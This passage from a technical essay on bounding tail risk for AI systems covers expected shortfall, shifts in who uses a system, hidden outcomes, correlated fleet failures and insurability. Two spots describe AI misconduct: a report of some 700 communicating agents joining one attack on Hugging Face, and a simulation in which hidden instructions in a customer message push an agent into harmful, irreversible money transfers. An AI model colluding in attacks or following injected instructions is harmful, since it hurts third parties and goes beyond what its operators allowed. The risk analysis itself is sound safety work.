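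These limits hold without a model of the tail, but only if the mean and standard deviation are right, and both can depend on the same unobserved conditions. In the example, errors to frail users account for 91% of the variance. A test that happened to contain none of them would give a standard deviation of about 0.31 and a 99.9% limit of about 10, well below the true ES. Moment bounds are therefore most useful when the mean and standard deviation come from a source that covers all users, such as several years of insurance claims.

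### A range for one unknown share

An evaluator often knows which condition matters but not how common it is. Suppose health statistics show only that 0 to 5% of the medication assistant's users are frail, and suppose any change in this share is offset by an equal and opposite change in the supervised share. With no frail users, the worst 0.1% of replies contains nine errors to users who are alone for every error to a supervised user, so ES at 99.9% is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. With 5% frail users, half of the tail is errors to frail users and half is errors to users who are alone, so ES is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. The identification interval is 9.1 to 55.

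Two unknowns together can widen the interval by more than either does alone. If the error rate for frail users could also be 2% instead of 1%, frail users making up 5% of the population would receive enough errors to fill the whole tail, and the upper end would be 100. The evaluator has to calculate ES for every combination of values that the evidence does not exclude.

Checking only the two ends of a range of mixtures can miss the highest ES. In an earlier example, two models of use each had an ES of 10 at 99%, but an equal mixture of them had 14.5. The highest value, 14.7, occurs when the model with the smaller, more frequent losses has a weight of 47%. ES is a concave function of the mix, so its highest value may be between the ends of the range, though its lowest is always at an end. Concavity also makes the highest value easy to find numerically.

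### When the population of use has changed

Sometimes the evaluator cannot say which condition will change. They may still be able to say that nothing will become much more common than it was in the test. Call one complete combination of query, output and condition a case, and suppose that no case is more than k times as common in use as in the test. Then

worst possible ES(α) in use = ES(1 − (1 − α)/k) in the test.

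The reason is that a case with probability p in the test has a probability of at most kp in use, and so a weight of at most kp/(1 − α) within the worst 1 − α share of use. ES in use is therefore a weighted average over test cases, with each weight subject to this limit. This average is highest when all the weight is on the worst (1 − α)/k of the test, where it equals the test ES at level 1 − (1 − α)/k. A real population could reach this value if it contained those worst cases k times as often as the test did, and everything else a little less often.

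When k = 10, the limit on ES at 99% equals the test ES at 99.9%. For the medication assistant, this raises the limit from 2.8 to 19.

| k | Highest ES at 99% in use | Highest ES at 99.9% in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 28 |
| 5 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 |

The 55 in the third row matches the figure for 5% frail users because a fivefold increase in frail users is one of the worst changes that k = 5 allows. But the bound also covers a condition that nobody thought to record, provided the test population included it in realistic proportions and the losses reflected it. If the evaluator knows the new mix exactly, reweighting the test set gives a single value instead of a bound.

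The bound does not cover conditions that are absent from the test, because any finite multiple of zero is zero. As k grows, the bound also depends on a more extreme part of the test's tail, so the evaluator soon has to extrapolate.

### Worst-case subpopulations

The same argument applies to the mean. If no case is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the mean loss in use is at most the test ES at level 1 − 1/k. This ES is also the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least 1/k of the test population, since no case can be more than k times as common in such a subgroup as in the whole population.

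Li and colleagues use this idea for worst-case subpopulations, but they first average the loss over people with the same recorded attributes, which excludes changes within those groups. For the medication assistant with k = 10, the mean loss can rise from 0.028 to 0.28 if any case can become more common, including errors. If only the mix of user types can change, each type keeps its 1% error rate. The worst mix is 10% frail users and 90% users who are alone, with a mean loss of 0.19. An evaluator who has good reason to think the error rates will stay the same can use the lower figure.

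Their estimator works in four steps:

1. Divide the data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model to predict the loss from the attributes, and find the threshold that separates the worst 1/k of predictions.
3. On the part set aside, average the worst 1/k of predictions. Then add a correction, which is the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the predicted worst group.
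4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

If the model predicts an average loss of 0.6 for the group it picks as worst and the actual average is 0.9, the correction adds 0.3. The estimate is then essentially that group's actual average loss. Because of the correction, the estimate's sampling error can fall as 1/√n even when the model improves more slowly. But if the model picks the wrong group, the estimate will tend to be too low, because the truly worst group has a higher average loss.

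Li and colleagues tested whether worst-case subpopulation loss helps to choose a model that will perform well on new data. They compared four image classifiers that identify land use from satellite photographs. On images from before 2014, three had an accuracy of 61%, while the fourth had an accuracy of 59% but the lowest average loss. Worst-case subpopulation loss was instead lowest for a version of CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had the lowest loss, at 2.84 compared with 2.94 to 3.55 for the others. For images from Africa, the gap was much larger, at 3.08 compared with 4.46 to 5.61. These results are encouraging, but four models and one change in the data are not enough to show that choosing a model by this measure usually works.

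The ES of average risk still does not bound the ES of individual losses. For the medication assistant at 99.9%, the first is 1 and the second is 19. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) adds a third measure that is easily confused with these two. It computes ES separately for each kind of case and then averages the results. Within each user type, the worst 0.1% of replies are all errors, so the separate values are 1, 10 and 100, and their average, weighted by the number of users, is 2.8. Because there are many supervised users, this average would hide the high ES for frail users.

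### A limit on how hidden cases differ

In other situations, the evaluator sees the outcome of interest for only some cases. For example, a hospital may know what happened to patients who came back but not to those who went elsewhere. The sensitivity parameter Γ limits how much the hidden cases can differ from the observed ones.

Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome among observed cases with certain recorded characteristics, and p₀ the probability among hidden cases with the same characteristics. Mansouri's model requires the odds of the outcome in the two groups to differ by at most a factor of Γ:

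1/Γ ≤ [p₀/(1 − p₀)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, hidden cases are just like observed ones. If half of the observed cases have the outcome and Γ = 2, the share among hidden cases lies between a third and two thirds.

Suppose half of the medication assistant's users answer a question about their health, and 1% of those who answer are frail. As before, any further frail users come out of the supervised group.

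| Γ | Frail share among users who did not answer | ES at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19 |
| 2 | 0.5% to 2.0% | 17 to 23 |
| 5 | 0.2% to 4.8% | 15 to 36 |
| 10 | 0.1% to 9.2% | 15 to 56 |
| No limit | 0 to 100% | 14 to 100 |

Mansouri derives the exact interval for ES when the outcome is a yes-or-no event and losses are bounded. The evaluator can calculate the loss from each possible outcome in every hidden case. To find the upper end, the evaluator gives the worse outcome its highest allowed probability in every hidden case, then applies Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula to the observed and hidden cases together. The lower end uses the lowest allowed probability instead.

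This works because the minimum formula depends on the excess loss (L − c)⁺, and subtracting a threshold never reverses which of two losses is larger. The same assignment of probabilities is therefore worst at every threshold c. Without this property, the evaluator would have to search over assignments and thresholds together. Mansouri also proves that every value between the interval's two ends is possible, so narrowing it requires more information or a stronger assumption.

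In one of the paper's examples, a model always predicts a probability of 0.2 for an event. Its squared-error loss is 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Half the outcomes are hidden, the event happened in a third of the observed cases, and Γ is 2. The probability of the event in hidden cases then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, so its overall probability lies between 0.27 and 0.42. ES at the 50% level is between 0.36 and 0.54.

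The odds limit can mislead when harms are rare. If p₁ is zero, any finite Γ forces p₀ to be zero too, because zero odds multiplied by Γ are still zero. An evaluator who sees no severe harm in a few hundred observed cases and sets p₁ to zero would therefore conclude that the hidden cases contain none either. When the count of observed harms is small, the evaluator should instead use an upper confidence limit for p₁. The model also cannot cover any kind of case whose outcomes are never recorded.

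### Identical records, opposite rankings

When some outcomes are hidden, the data may not even show which of two systems has the lower average loss. Mansouri imagines a population in which the records show the outcome for 25% of cases, and half of those outcomes are 0 and half are 1. One system always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so both systems have an average loss of 0.5 on the recorded cases.

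| Outcomes in the hidden 75% | ES at 50%, always predicts 0 | ES at 50%, always predicts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Two versions of a medication assistant could be in this position if one always recommended the standard dose and the other always recommended the reduced dose for frail patients.

The example puts no limit on the hidden outcomes, so the Γ model does not cover it. Even a moderate limit does not determine the ranking of the two predictors. With Γ = 2, between a third and two thirds of the hidden outcomes are ones, and ES is between 0.75 and 1 for both predictors.

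### Which hidden outcomes to recover

An evaluator can sometimes recover hidden outcomes at a cost, for instance by telephoning users or linking hospital records. Some outcomes are worth much more than others. At a fixed threshold c, Mansouri shows that the best order is by

(range of allowed probabilities) × (difference in excess loss between the two outcomes) / (cost of recovery).

Recovering a case's outcome adds little or nothing if the loss would be nearly the same under either outcome, or if both possible losses are below the threshold.

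A correct reply from the medication assistant harms no one, so whether the recipient was frail does not affect ES. An operator who tested 10,000 replies and can contact 100 users should contact those who received the roughly 100 errors. A random sample of 100 users would include about one who received an error.

Mansouri tried the rule on 53,367 loans with known repayment outcomes from the lending company LendingClub. He hid more than half of the outcomes, making the odds of seeing an outcome one-third as high for defaults as for repayments, and repeated this 20 times. He then recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes and measured how much the gap between the upper and lower limits shrank.

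| Rule for choosing outcomes to recover | Median share of the gap removed |
|---|---|
| Mansouri's rule | 61% |
| Random choice | 16% |
| Cases least likely to have a recorded outcome | 9% |
| Cases where the prediction was most uncertain | 0% |

The last rule did badly because a prediction near 50% has about the same squared error whether or not the borrower defaults. The 61% refers to an estimated gap at one fixed threshold, not to the width of the ES interval. In a second experiment, Mansouri retrained the prediction model after each batch of recovered outcomes and measured the interval's width. The final median width was 0.035 with his rule and 0.067 with random choice, down from 0.097 at the start. Both experiments used loans that the company had made, so they do not show how well the rule works for outcomes that are missing for unknown reasons.

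A system with a narrow interval is not necessarily safe. A model that predicts 50% for every loan has a squared error of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome, so its ES is also exactly 0.25, far below the fitted models' ES of about 0.85 at the 95% level. But its average loss is 0.25, compared with about 0.135 for the fitted models, and a lender cannot use its predictions to tell loans apart.

### Effects on individuals that nobody can observe

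Let D be the extra loss that the AI system causes one person compared with not having it. Following up every user would still not reveal D. An experiment can measure only τ(X), the average of D among people with recorded characteristics X. Kallus gives bounds on the tail of D, restated here with losses as positive numbers.

The lower limit on harm is the ES of the average effects:

ES of D ≥ ES of τ(X)

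This follows from the earlier result that averaging never raises ES. If the 10% of people ranked as worst affected by their recorded characteristics lose 2 each on average, then the 10% who are actually worst affected lose at least 2 each on average. Recording more characteristics can raise this lower bound but never reduce it.

An upper limit requires an assumption about how much people with the same characteristics differ. If nobody's extra loss exceeds the average for similar people by more than b, then the ES of D is at most b above the ES of τ(X). A maximum difference is hard to justify, so Kallus also gives a limit based on the variance σ²(X) of D among similar people:

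ES of D ≤ min over c of { c + E[ τ(X) − c + √((τ(X) − c)² + σ²(X)) ] / (2(1 − α)) }

This is the minimum formula with the average excess replaced by the largest value that the mean and variance allow. If X contains no information, the formula reduces to mean + sd × √(α/(1 − α)), which is the bound from summary statistics.

The variance depends on the correlation ρ between a person's losses with and without the system. If v₁ and v₀ are the variances of those two losses among similar people, then

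σ² = v₁ + v₀ − 2ρ√(v₁v₀).

An experiment reveals v₁ and v₀ but not ρ. Setting ρ to −1 gives the largest possible variance, and so an upper limit that holds for any value of ρ. Someone who thinks that the same people tend to do badly under both conditions can defend a higher ρ and obtain a narrower interval.

Kallus used French job-search data to study a hypothetical switch from private to public counselling. On average, the switch raised the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90% interval −0.35 to 2.8). At the same confidence level, the bound showed that some group making up 56% of the population would be worse off on average. When Kallus described people by only four characteristics, he found no significant risk. A reassuring lower limit on harm may therefore just mean that the recorded characteristics do not separate the people who gain from those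 who lose. When he assumed ρ = 1 among similar people, the upper limit was close to the lower one, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from not knowing ρ.

These limits use only averages and variances, so other known facts can tighten them. In the earlier comparison where users would err just as often without the medication assistant, the average extra loss is zero for every type of user, so the lower limit is zero. With ρ = −1 and no information about user types, the upper limit at 99.9% is about 66. But a person's extra loss cannot exceed their loss with the assistant, which lowers the upper limit on the ES of D to 19. The ES is 0 if errors with and without the assistant always coincide, and 19 if they never do.

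### Defending a value of k or Γ

The evaluator cannot estimate k or Γ from the data that leave the risk unidentified, so they need outside evidence. For k, the best evidence is usually how much the mix of users and queries has varied between months, between customers or after earlier launches. If the share of frail users at ten hospitals ranged from 0.5% to 4% and the test had 1%, k should be at least 4. It also has to cover changes that occur together. If frail users could become three times as common and the share of their questions about combining drugs could double, such questions from frail users could become six times as common.

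People usually find it easier to judge a probability than an odds ratio. Mansouri therefore suggests asking an expert for a range of probabilities among the hidden cases and converting it:

Γ = the larger of odds(upper)/odds(p₁) and odds(p₁)/odds(lower)

If 10% of observed cases had the outcome and the expert thinks the share among hidden cases is between 5% and 20%, Γ is 2.25. The expert has to consider each kind of case, because a single Γ must cover the kind where hidden and observed outcomes differ most.

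A small follow-up study gives better evidence, provided it samples the hidden cases at random, because users who volunteer may not represent the rest. The study also supports a value of Γ only at the level of detail it measured. Hidden and observed users may have similar outcomes within each age group but differ widely within combinations of age and illness, so an analysis that uses those combinations needs separate evidence for Γ.

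The evaluator can also report the parameter value at which a conclusion would fail. Suppose that the highest acceptable ES for the medication assistant at 99.9% is 30. In the example where half of the users answered the health question, ES stays below 30 as long as Γ is below 3.5, the value at which 3.4% of the users who did not answer are frail. A pharmacist can judge whether that percentage is plausible without knowing anything about ES. For a change in the population, the conclusion would fail at k = 2.2.

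Mansouri did this when comparing three models that predict loan defaults. On accepted loans, a model trained to give extra weight to defaults had the lowest ES at 95%, at 0.66 compared with about 0.80 for the other two. Once he extended the estimates to all 390,644 applicants, it had the highest, even with Γ = 1. The model with the lowest ES among all applicants kept its advantage over ordinary logistic regression up to a Γ of about 2.2. But nearly half the applicants had credit scores below the company's minimum, and none of them had received a loan. Their estimates are extrapolated from other borrowers, and Γ does not measure how large the extrapolation error could be.

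### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A range from 9.1 to 55 may be too wide to help someone decide whether to release a product. Worst-case bounds also assume that every unknown turns out as badly as the limits allow, which will rarely happen. With k = 10, the highest possible ES for the medication assistant at 99.9% is 100, which is the largest loss on the scale, so the bound adds nothing to what was known before testing.

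However, a single number would leave the ambiguity in place and rest on an assumption that the reader might not notice. In the loan experiment, Mansouri knew all the outcomes, so he could check which of two models had the lower ES. When he assumed that hidden loans were like observed ones (Γ = 1), he could rank the models in all 120 comparisons, but 16 of the rankings were wrong. With Γ = 3, the value he had used to hide the outcomes, he could rank two models only when their intervals did not overlap.

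| Assumption | Comparisons | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1, both levels | 120 | 120 | 16 |
| Γ = 3, ES at 95% | 60 | 37 | 0 |
| Γ = 3, ES at 90% | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The last row supports the objection, because intervals that never settle a comparison cannot guide a choice. In the row above it, the intervals are wide enough to avoid mistakes and still settle most comparisons. The test somewhat favoured the method, since Mansouri knew the right value of Γ. When he assumed a value below 2, none of the intervals contained the true ES.

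Many decisions depend on only one end of the interval. An ES between 9.1 and 55 meets a limit of 60 and fails a limit of 5. For a limit inside the interval, the evaluator should look for the unknown that contributes most to the interval's width. In the medication example, this is the share of frail users. A survey showing that the share is at most 2% would cut the upper end from 55 to 28, which no number of additional test replies could do.

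## Total harm when failures share a cause

An operator, an insurer or a regulator usually wants to know how bad a whole period could be, which the tail of a single reply does not show. Suppose the medication assistant gives a million replies in a period and its errors are independent. The total loss is then close to normally distributed, with a mean of 28,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,050. ES at 99% for a normal distribution is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 30,800 here, so the loss in the worst 1% of periods is on average only about a tenth higher than the mean.

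Now suppose that in 2% of periods the operator installs a faulty update, which raises the error rate from 1% to 10% for all users. The mean total loss in those periods is 280,000. The worst 1% of periods are the worse half of the faulty ones, so ES at 99% is about 283,000, nine times as high as before.

The faulty updates have little effect on the other figures. The mean over all periods rises from 28,000 to 33,000, and ES at 99% for a single reply rises from 2.8 to 3.1.

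### The common-factor model

The update is a common factor, meaning a condition that affects many losses at once. Within any one period, the errors are still independent of each other. What makes the total so variable is that all million replies have the same error rate, and that rate differs between periods. The variance of the total over n replies has two parts:

Var(total) = n × (average variance of one reply within a period) + n² × (variance between periods of the mean loss per reply)

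Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per reply. The first part then shrinks as n grows, while the second stays the same. Adding users therefore averages out chance variation between replies but doesn't reduce the variance from a fault that affects every user.

| Replies in the period | ES at 99% divided by replies, independent errors | The same, with a faulty update in 2% of periods |
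|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.038 | 0.288 |
| 1 million | 0.031 | 0.283 |
| 10 million | 0.029 | 0.281 |
| No limit | 0.028 | 0.280 |

The losses from two replies in the same period have a correlation of only 0.001, but over a million replies this makes the variance of the total loss about 960 times what it would be if the losses were uncorrelated.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive the limit for a large fleet of AI agents built on one model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Suppose a shared shock occurs with probability p and adds M to the average loss, and the agents' separate losses have a mean of μ. If p is at most 1 − α, then as the fleet grows

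ES(α) → M × p/(1 − α) + μ.

The limit does not depend on the number of agents. In the medication example, M is 0.252 and μ is 0.028, but p is 2%, which is more than 1 − α. Every period in the tail then includes the shock, so the limit is M + μ, or 0.28. If faulty updates occurred in only 0.5% of periods, the formula would apply and give 154,000 for a million replies. The true value is about 155,500, because some chance variation remains at that size.

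Agents that communicate can also fail together. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the same attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Nagaraj and Lee model such interaction by adding λ times the average harm of the other agents to each agent's harm. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. In a large fleet, a constant λ raises the mean but creates no tail unless the agents also face a shared shock. If agents copy each other more under stress, however, λ becomes a common factor, and the fleet has a tail even if no two agents use the same model.

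### Using several vendors

Suppose two vendors each supply half of the medication assistant's replies, and each has faulty updates in 2% of periods, independently of the other. ES at 99% falls from 283,000 to about 162,000 because both vendors are rarely faulty at once, even though faults now occur more often, in about 4% of periods.

If both vendors build on the same model and the fault is in that model, ES stays at 283,000. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers, who may buy from different companies whose products share one model. It also notes that sharing helps in one way, because one repair fixes the fault for everyone.

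Different models can fail together if they have learned similar habits. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) placed language-model agents in simulated financial markets. When the agents received adversarial information, their failures coincided, and the market's tracking error was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. Using more varied models from more providers did not address the main cause. These results come from simulations, but they are a reason not to assume that models from different suppliers fail independently.

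Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention or less sharing can lower the part of the tail that comes from irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that monitoring works only after the harmful action, which is true of a single action. But a faulty update causes new errors for as long as it runs, so the assumption fits a sudden simultaneous attack better than a slow fault. If the operator of the medication assistant always noticed the fault after a tenth of the period and removed it, ES at 99% would fall from 283,000 to about 54,000.

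### A simulated attack and its assumptions

Nagaraj and Lee also simulate a customer-service agent that can move money. They write expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its reach. An attack, such as hidden instructions in a customer's message, raises all three at once, so multiplying their separate averages underestimates expected harm. For example, if two factors both equal 1 in 97% of sessions and both equal 10 in the other 3%, each averages 1.27 and the product of the averages is 1.6, but the average of the product is 4.0.

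In the simulation, the expected financial loss per session is $1,775, which is 2.1 times the $838 calculated from separate averages. The 99.9% quantile is $373,084, or 210 times the expected loss. Attacks occur in 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all the inputs and call them illustrative:

- The attack rate is 3%, and the correlation between sessions in the variable that triggers attacks is 0.55.
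- An attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each of 12 steps from 0.4% to 18%.
- It lowers the recoverable share of ordinary losses from 85% to 25% and multiplies the reach by 2.5.
- It raises the chance of an irreversible transfer, with a median of $80,000, from 0.5% to 10%.

The ratios of 2.1 and 210 therefore show how misleading separate averages can be under plausible assumptions, and are not estimates for any real agent. Both ratios describe a single session, so they reflect dependence among the causes of one loss, for example when frail users ask harder questions.

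Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much money a fleet needs per agent to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. With 256 agents, the figure is $153 each if they are independent and $782 each if they share a model. The expected loss is $59 per agent in every case.

The assumed correlation matters much more here than it does for one session. In the underlying credit-risk model, an attack reaches an agent when a shared normal variable and a private one together cross a threshold. At the edge of the worst 1% of draws of the shared variable, the share of agents under attack is

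Φ( (Φ⁻¹(π) + 2.33 × √r) / √(1 − r) ),

where π is the average attack rate, r is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With π at 3% and r at 0.55, this is 41% of agents. With r at 0.1 it is 11%, and with r at zero it is 3%. Someone estimating the tail for a real fleet would need evidence about r, and tests of one agent at a time provide none.

### One period is one observation

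A million replies under the same update provide a lot of information about that update's error rate, but they count as only one observation of how often updates go wrong. Suppose the medication assistant has run for 24 monthly periods without a faulty update. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty months is still about 12%. If the true share were 2%, the chance of seeing no faulty months in that time would be 62%.

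Even if the evaluator knew that a faulty update would multiply the error rate by ten, ES at 99% could range from 30,800, if updates never fail, to about 286,000, if 12% of them do. Records from many products would narrow this range if their updates were similar enough to compare, but more replies per month would not.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance methods to AI subscriptions, reaches a similar conclusion about a drop in model quality that affects all users. Too few AI catastrophes have happened to estimate how strongly extreme losses tend to occur together. According to the paper, the only apparent way to calibrate a model of these joint losses is to use similar events, such as cloud outages, attacks through shared software, and earlier model releases that made a product worse.

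The choice of model can matter as much as the data. A copula is a function that combines individual loss distributions into a joint one, so the analyst can choose the dependence between losses separately. Two common choices are the normal copula and the t copula. If the correlation is 0.5 and one of two losses is in its worst 0.1%, the chance that the other is too is about 5% under the normal copula and 26% under a t copula with four degrees of freedom. A few years of ordinary losses may not be enough to tell which copula fits better.

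### Borrowed loss distributions

If an AI system has no loss history, the evaluator can borrow a distribution from something similar. Perrier calls these lookalike distributions and describes two ways to use them. The first is the mixture from the warehouse robot example, in which an extreme failure has a small probability ε. In the second, the evaluator assumes that the AI system behaves like whatever it replaced, then refits the distribution as new data arrive. Either version can supply the loss distribution for one stage of a larger process, such as forecasting, picking or delivery in a warehouse business. A simulation draws a loss for each stage, using a copula or a table of failure states to link the stages, and adds up the losses.

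The method helps find which stage matters most and shows how a delay in one stage can spread to the others. But its tail is mostly an assumption, because experts may have to choose the parameters for Perrier's extreme failures. Suppose ε is 0.1%, ordinary losses are negligible, and extreme losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of 100 and a tail index of ξ. ES at 99.9% is then the mean extreme loss, 100/(1 − ξ), which is 125 if the expert chooses a ξ of 0.2 and 500 if the choice is 0.8.

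Updating corrects such a choice only slowly. With ε at 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 uses contain no extreme failure. Perrier recommends testing the fit after each update, but data without such a failure will usually fit the borrowed distribution well. This makes the second version riskier, because it includes no new failures specific to the AI system until one has happened. I would use it to estimate average performance but not ES.

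### Expert estimates of cyber misuse

For deliberate misuse, there may be no comparable machine to take data from, so analysts turn to experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. The paper first estimates these factors without AI, then estimates how they change as AI systems score higher on two benchmarks of hacking skill.

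Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the risk models, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models simulating experts made the estimates for the other risk models, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

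Murray and colleagues express risk as expected annual damage, and the spread in their results shows how uncertain the experts are about that figure, not how actual losses are distributed. Suppose every expert is certain that an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cause $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is then $10 million with no spread, so the 95th percentile of the experts' answers is also $10 million. But ES at 99% for the year's actual damage is $1 billion. To estimate that, an analyst has to simulate whether the attack happens and how much damage it causes.

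The spread also depends on whether the experts are human or simulated. The simulated experts predicted less added risk. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI, but this does not show that their estimates were more accurate.

The four factors in these models also share a cause, since a better AI system could raise them all together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI doubles every factor or changes none of them. Risk then rises by a factor of 16 or not at all, which averages to a factor of 8.5. Multiplying the four factors' average increases of 1.5 gives only 5.1. The same AI system could also raise the risk in several of the nine models at once. The expected damages can still be added, since dependence does not affect the mean of a sum, but the sum of the separate ES values is only an upper limit on the total ES.

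### Outcomes nobody has listed

All these methods need a list of things that can go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes a way to keep moving events from the third group into the second. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each.

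The idea of estimating losses from detailed scenarios comes from terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. With these details, an insurer can count the buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. An underwriter can't do this with a vague scenario such as "AI helps someone build a weapon", because it doesn't specify where the harm occurs or how far it spreads.

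Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, each has a random cost, and the total loss by time t is the sum:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and Zᵢ is the harm from the i-th event. The basic version assumes that events are independent, so if one flaw causes several catastrophes, they have to be modeled as a single large event.

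If the estimates for the listed events are correct, leaving events off the list can only make ES too low, because extra losses never reduce the total. The error can be large. Suppose the only listed catastrophe happens once in 200 years on average and causes a loss of 100. ES at 99% for one year is about 50. If an unlisted catastrophe is equally frequent and causes a loss of 1,000, the true ES is about 550, but no one could detect the error from the first calculation alone.

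Two teams could list scenarios separately to get a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic works for scenarios. If one team lists 40 and the other 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60, so about ten are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the same obvious scenarios. This method also doesn't measure how much harm the missing scenarios would cause.

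Scenarios can also exaggerate risk. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, and readers may mistake vividness for probability. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the writers, and they use a mathematical model to support their argument that pricing a specific chain of events can temper excessive pessimism. A useful test would be to have several underwriters price the same scenarios separately and see how much their prices differ.

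### A value-at-risk without the tail

Analysts sometimes simulate the tail of a loss distribution and then discard it. In *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, Enríquez (2025) simulates 1,000 years of losses from an attack that corrupts an AI system's data. The average annual loss is $55,884, the 10th percentile is $30,743 and the 90th is $87,879. Because the distribution is unstable near its ends, Enríquez discards everything outside those two percentiles and uses the 95th percentile of the rest, $81,589, as his "AI value-at-risk".

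The remaining 80% of simulated years start at the 10th percentile, so the 95th percentile within them is at

0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.86

of the full distribution. Losses exceed the reported figure in about 14% of simulated years, not 5%. Raising the confidence level does not fix this. Even at 100%, the figure could not go above the original 90th percentile.

The same cut would discard every period with a faulty update from the medication assistant's total loss. The reported value-at-risk would be about 29,200, compared with a 99% expected shortfall of 283,000.

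Estimates at the ends of the distribution are unstable with 1,000 simulated years, because only ten fall beyond the 99% level. Simulating more years fixes this and takes a computer seconds. But the inputs also limit how bad a simulated year can be. Enríquez allows at most ten attacks a year, each with at most $8,000 in lost productivity and $14,000 in fines. If these are strict limits, no simulated year can cost more than $220,000, however many are run.

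### How insurers handle losses they cannot price

Insurers lose money if they misjudge tail risk, so their behaviour is some evidence of what they think they can estimate. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. It reports that insurers variously exclude AI losses, amend existing policies, sell specific AI cover, or leave AI unmentioned. It also identifies five ways AI could cause accumulation, where losses build up across several types of insurance.

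The simplest protection is a limit on each policy. An insurer with a limit K pays the smaller of the loss and K, so its expected payment is

∫ P(L > t) dt, with t running from 0 to K.

The expected payment doesn't depend on how losses above K are distributed. If P(L > t) is 1/t for t above 1, the mean loss is infinite, but the expected payment is 1 + log K, which is 5.6 with a limit of 100 and 7.9 with a limit of 1,000. The insurer can therefore price the policy without knowing the part of the tail that is hardest to estimate, and the customer bears the losses above K.

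Insurance limits are low compared with what AI companies might owe. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. The $50 million limit is therefore not an estimate of the largest likely loss.

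Policy limits do not protect an insurer from a fault shared across many policies. One upstream failure that triggered 1,000 policies with limits of $50 million each could cost $50 billion. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They cannot price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

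Insurers cover other disasters that hit many customers together, such as hurricanes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why those are easier to insure. A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses, and its damage grows with a physical intensity that people can measure, such as wind speed. A shared AI model links its users' losses in a different way, and there is no equivalent measure. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, as reported in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, points out that current AI evaluation methods do not measure whether failures could affect several insured companies at the same time.

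Insurers can also exclude AI altogether. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Most cover is still silent, meaning it neither includes nor excludes AI. Aon puts over 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to the Hindustan Times article. Insurers may therefore already hold a large shared exposure that they never priced.

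An insurer may refuse a risk because it is high or because the customer knows much more about it than the insurer does, so a refusal to cover AI doesn't show that the tail risk is large. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists very large possible losses and unequal information among the main obstacles to covering generative AI. Sellers of AI insurance also have an interest in high loss estimates. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate of about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe, made by a company that insures AI agents.

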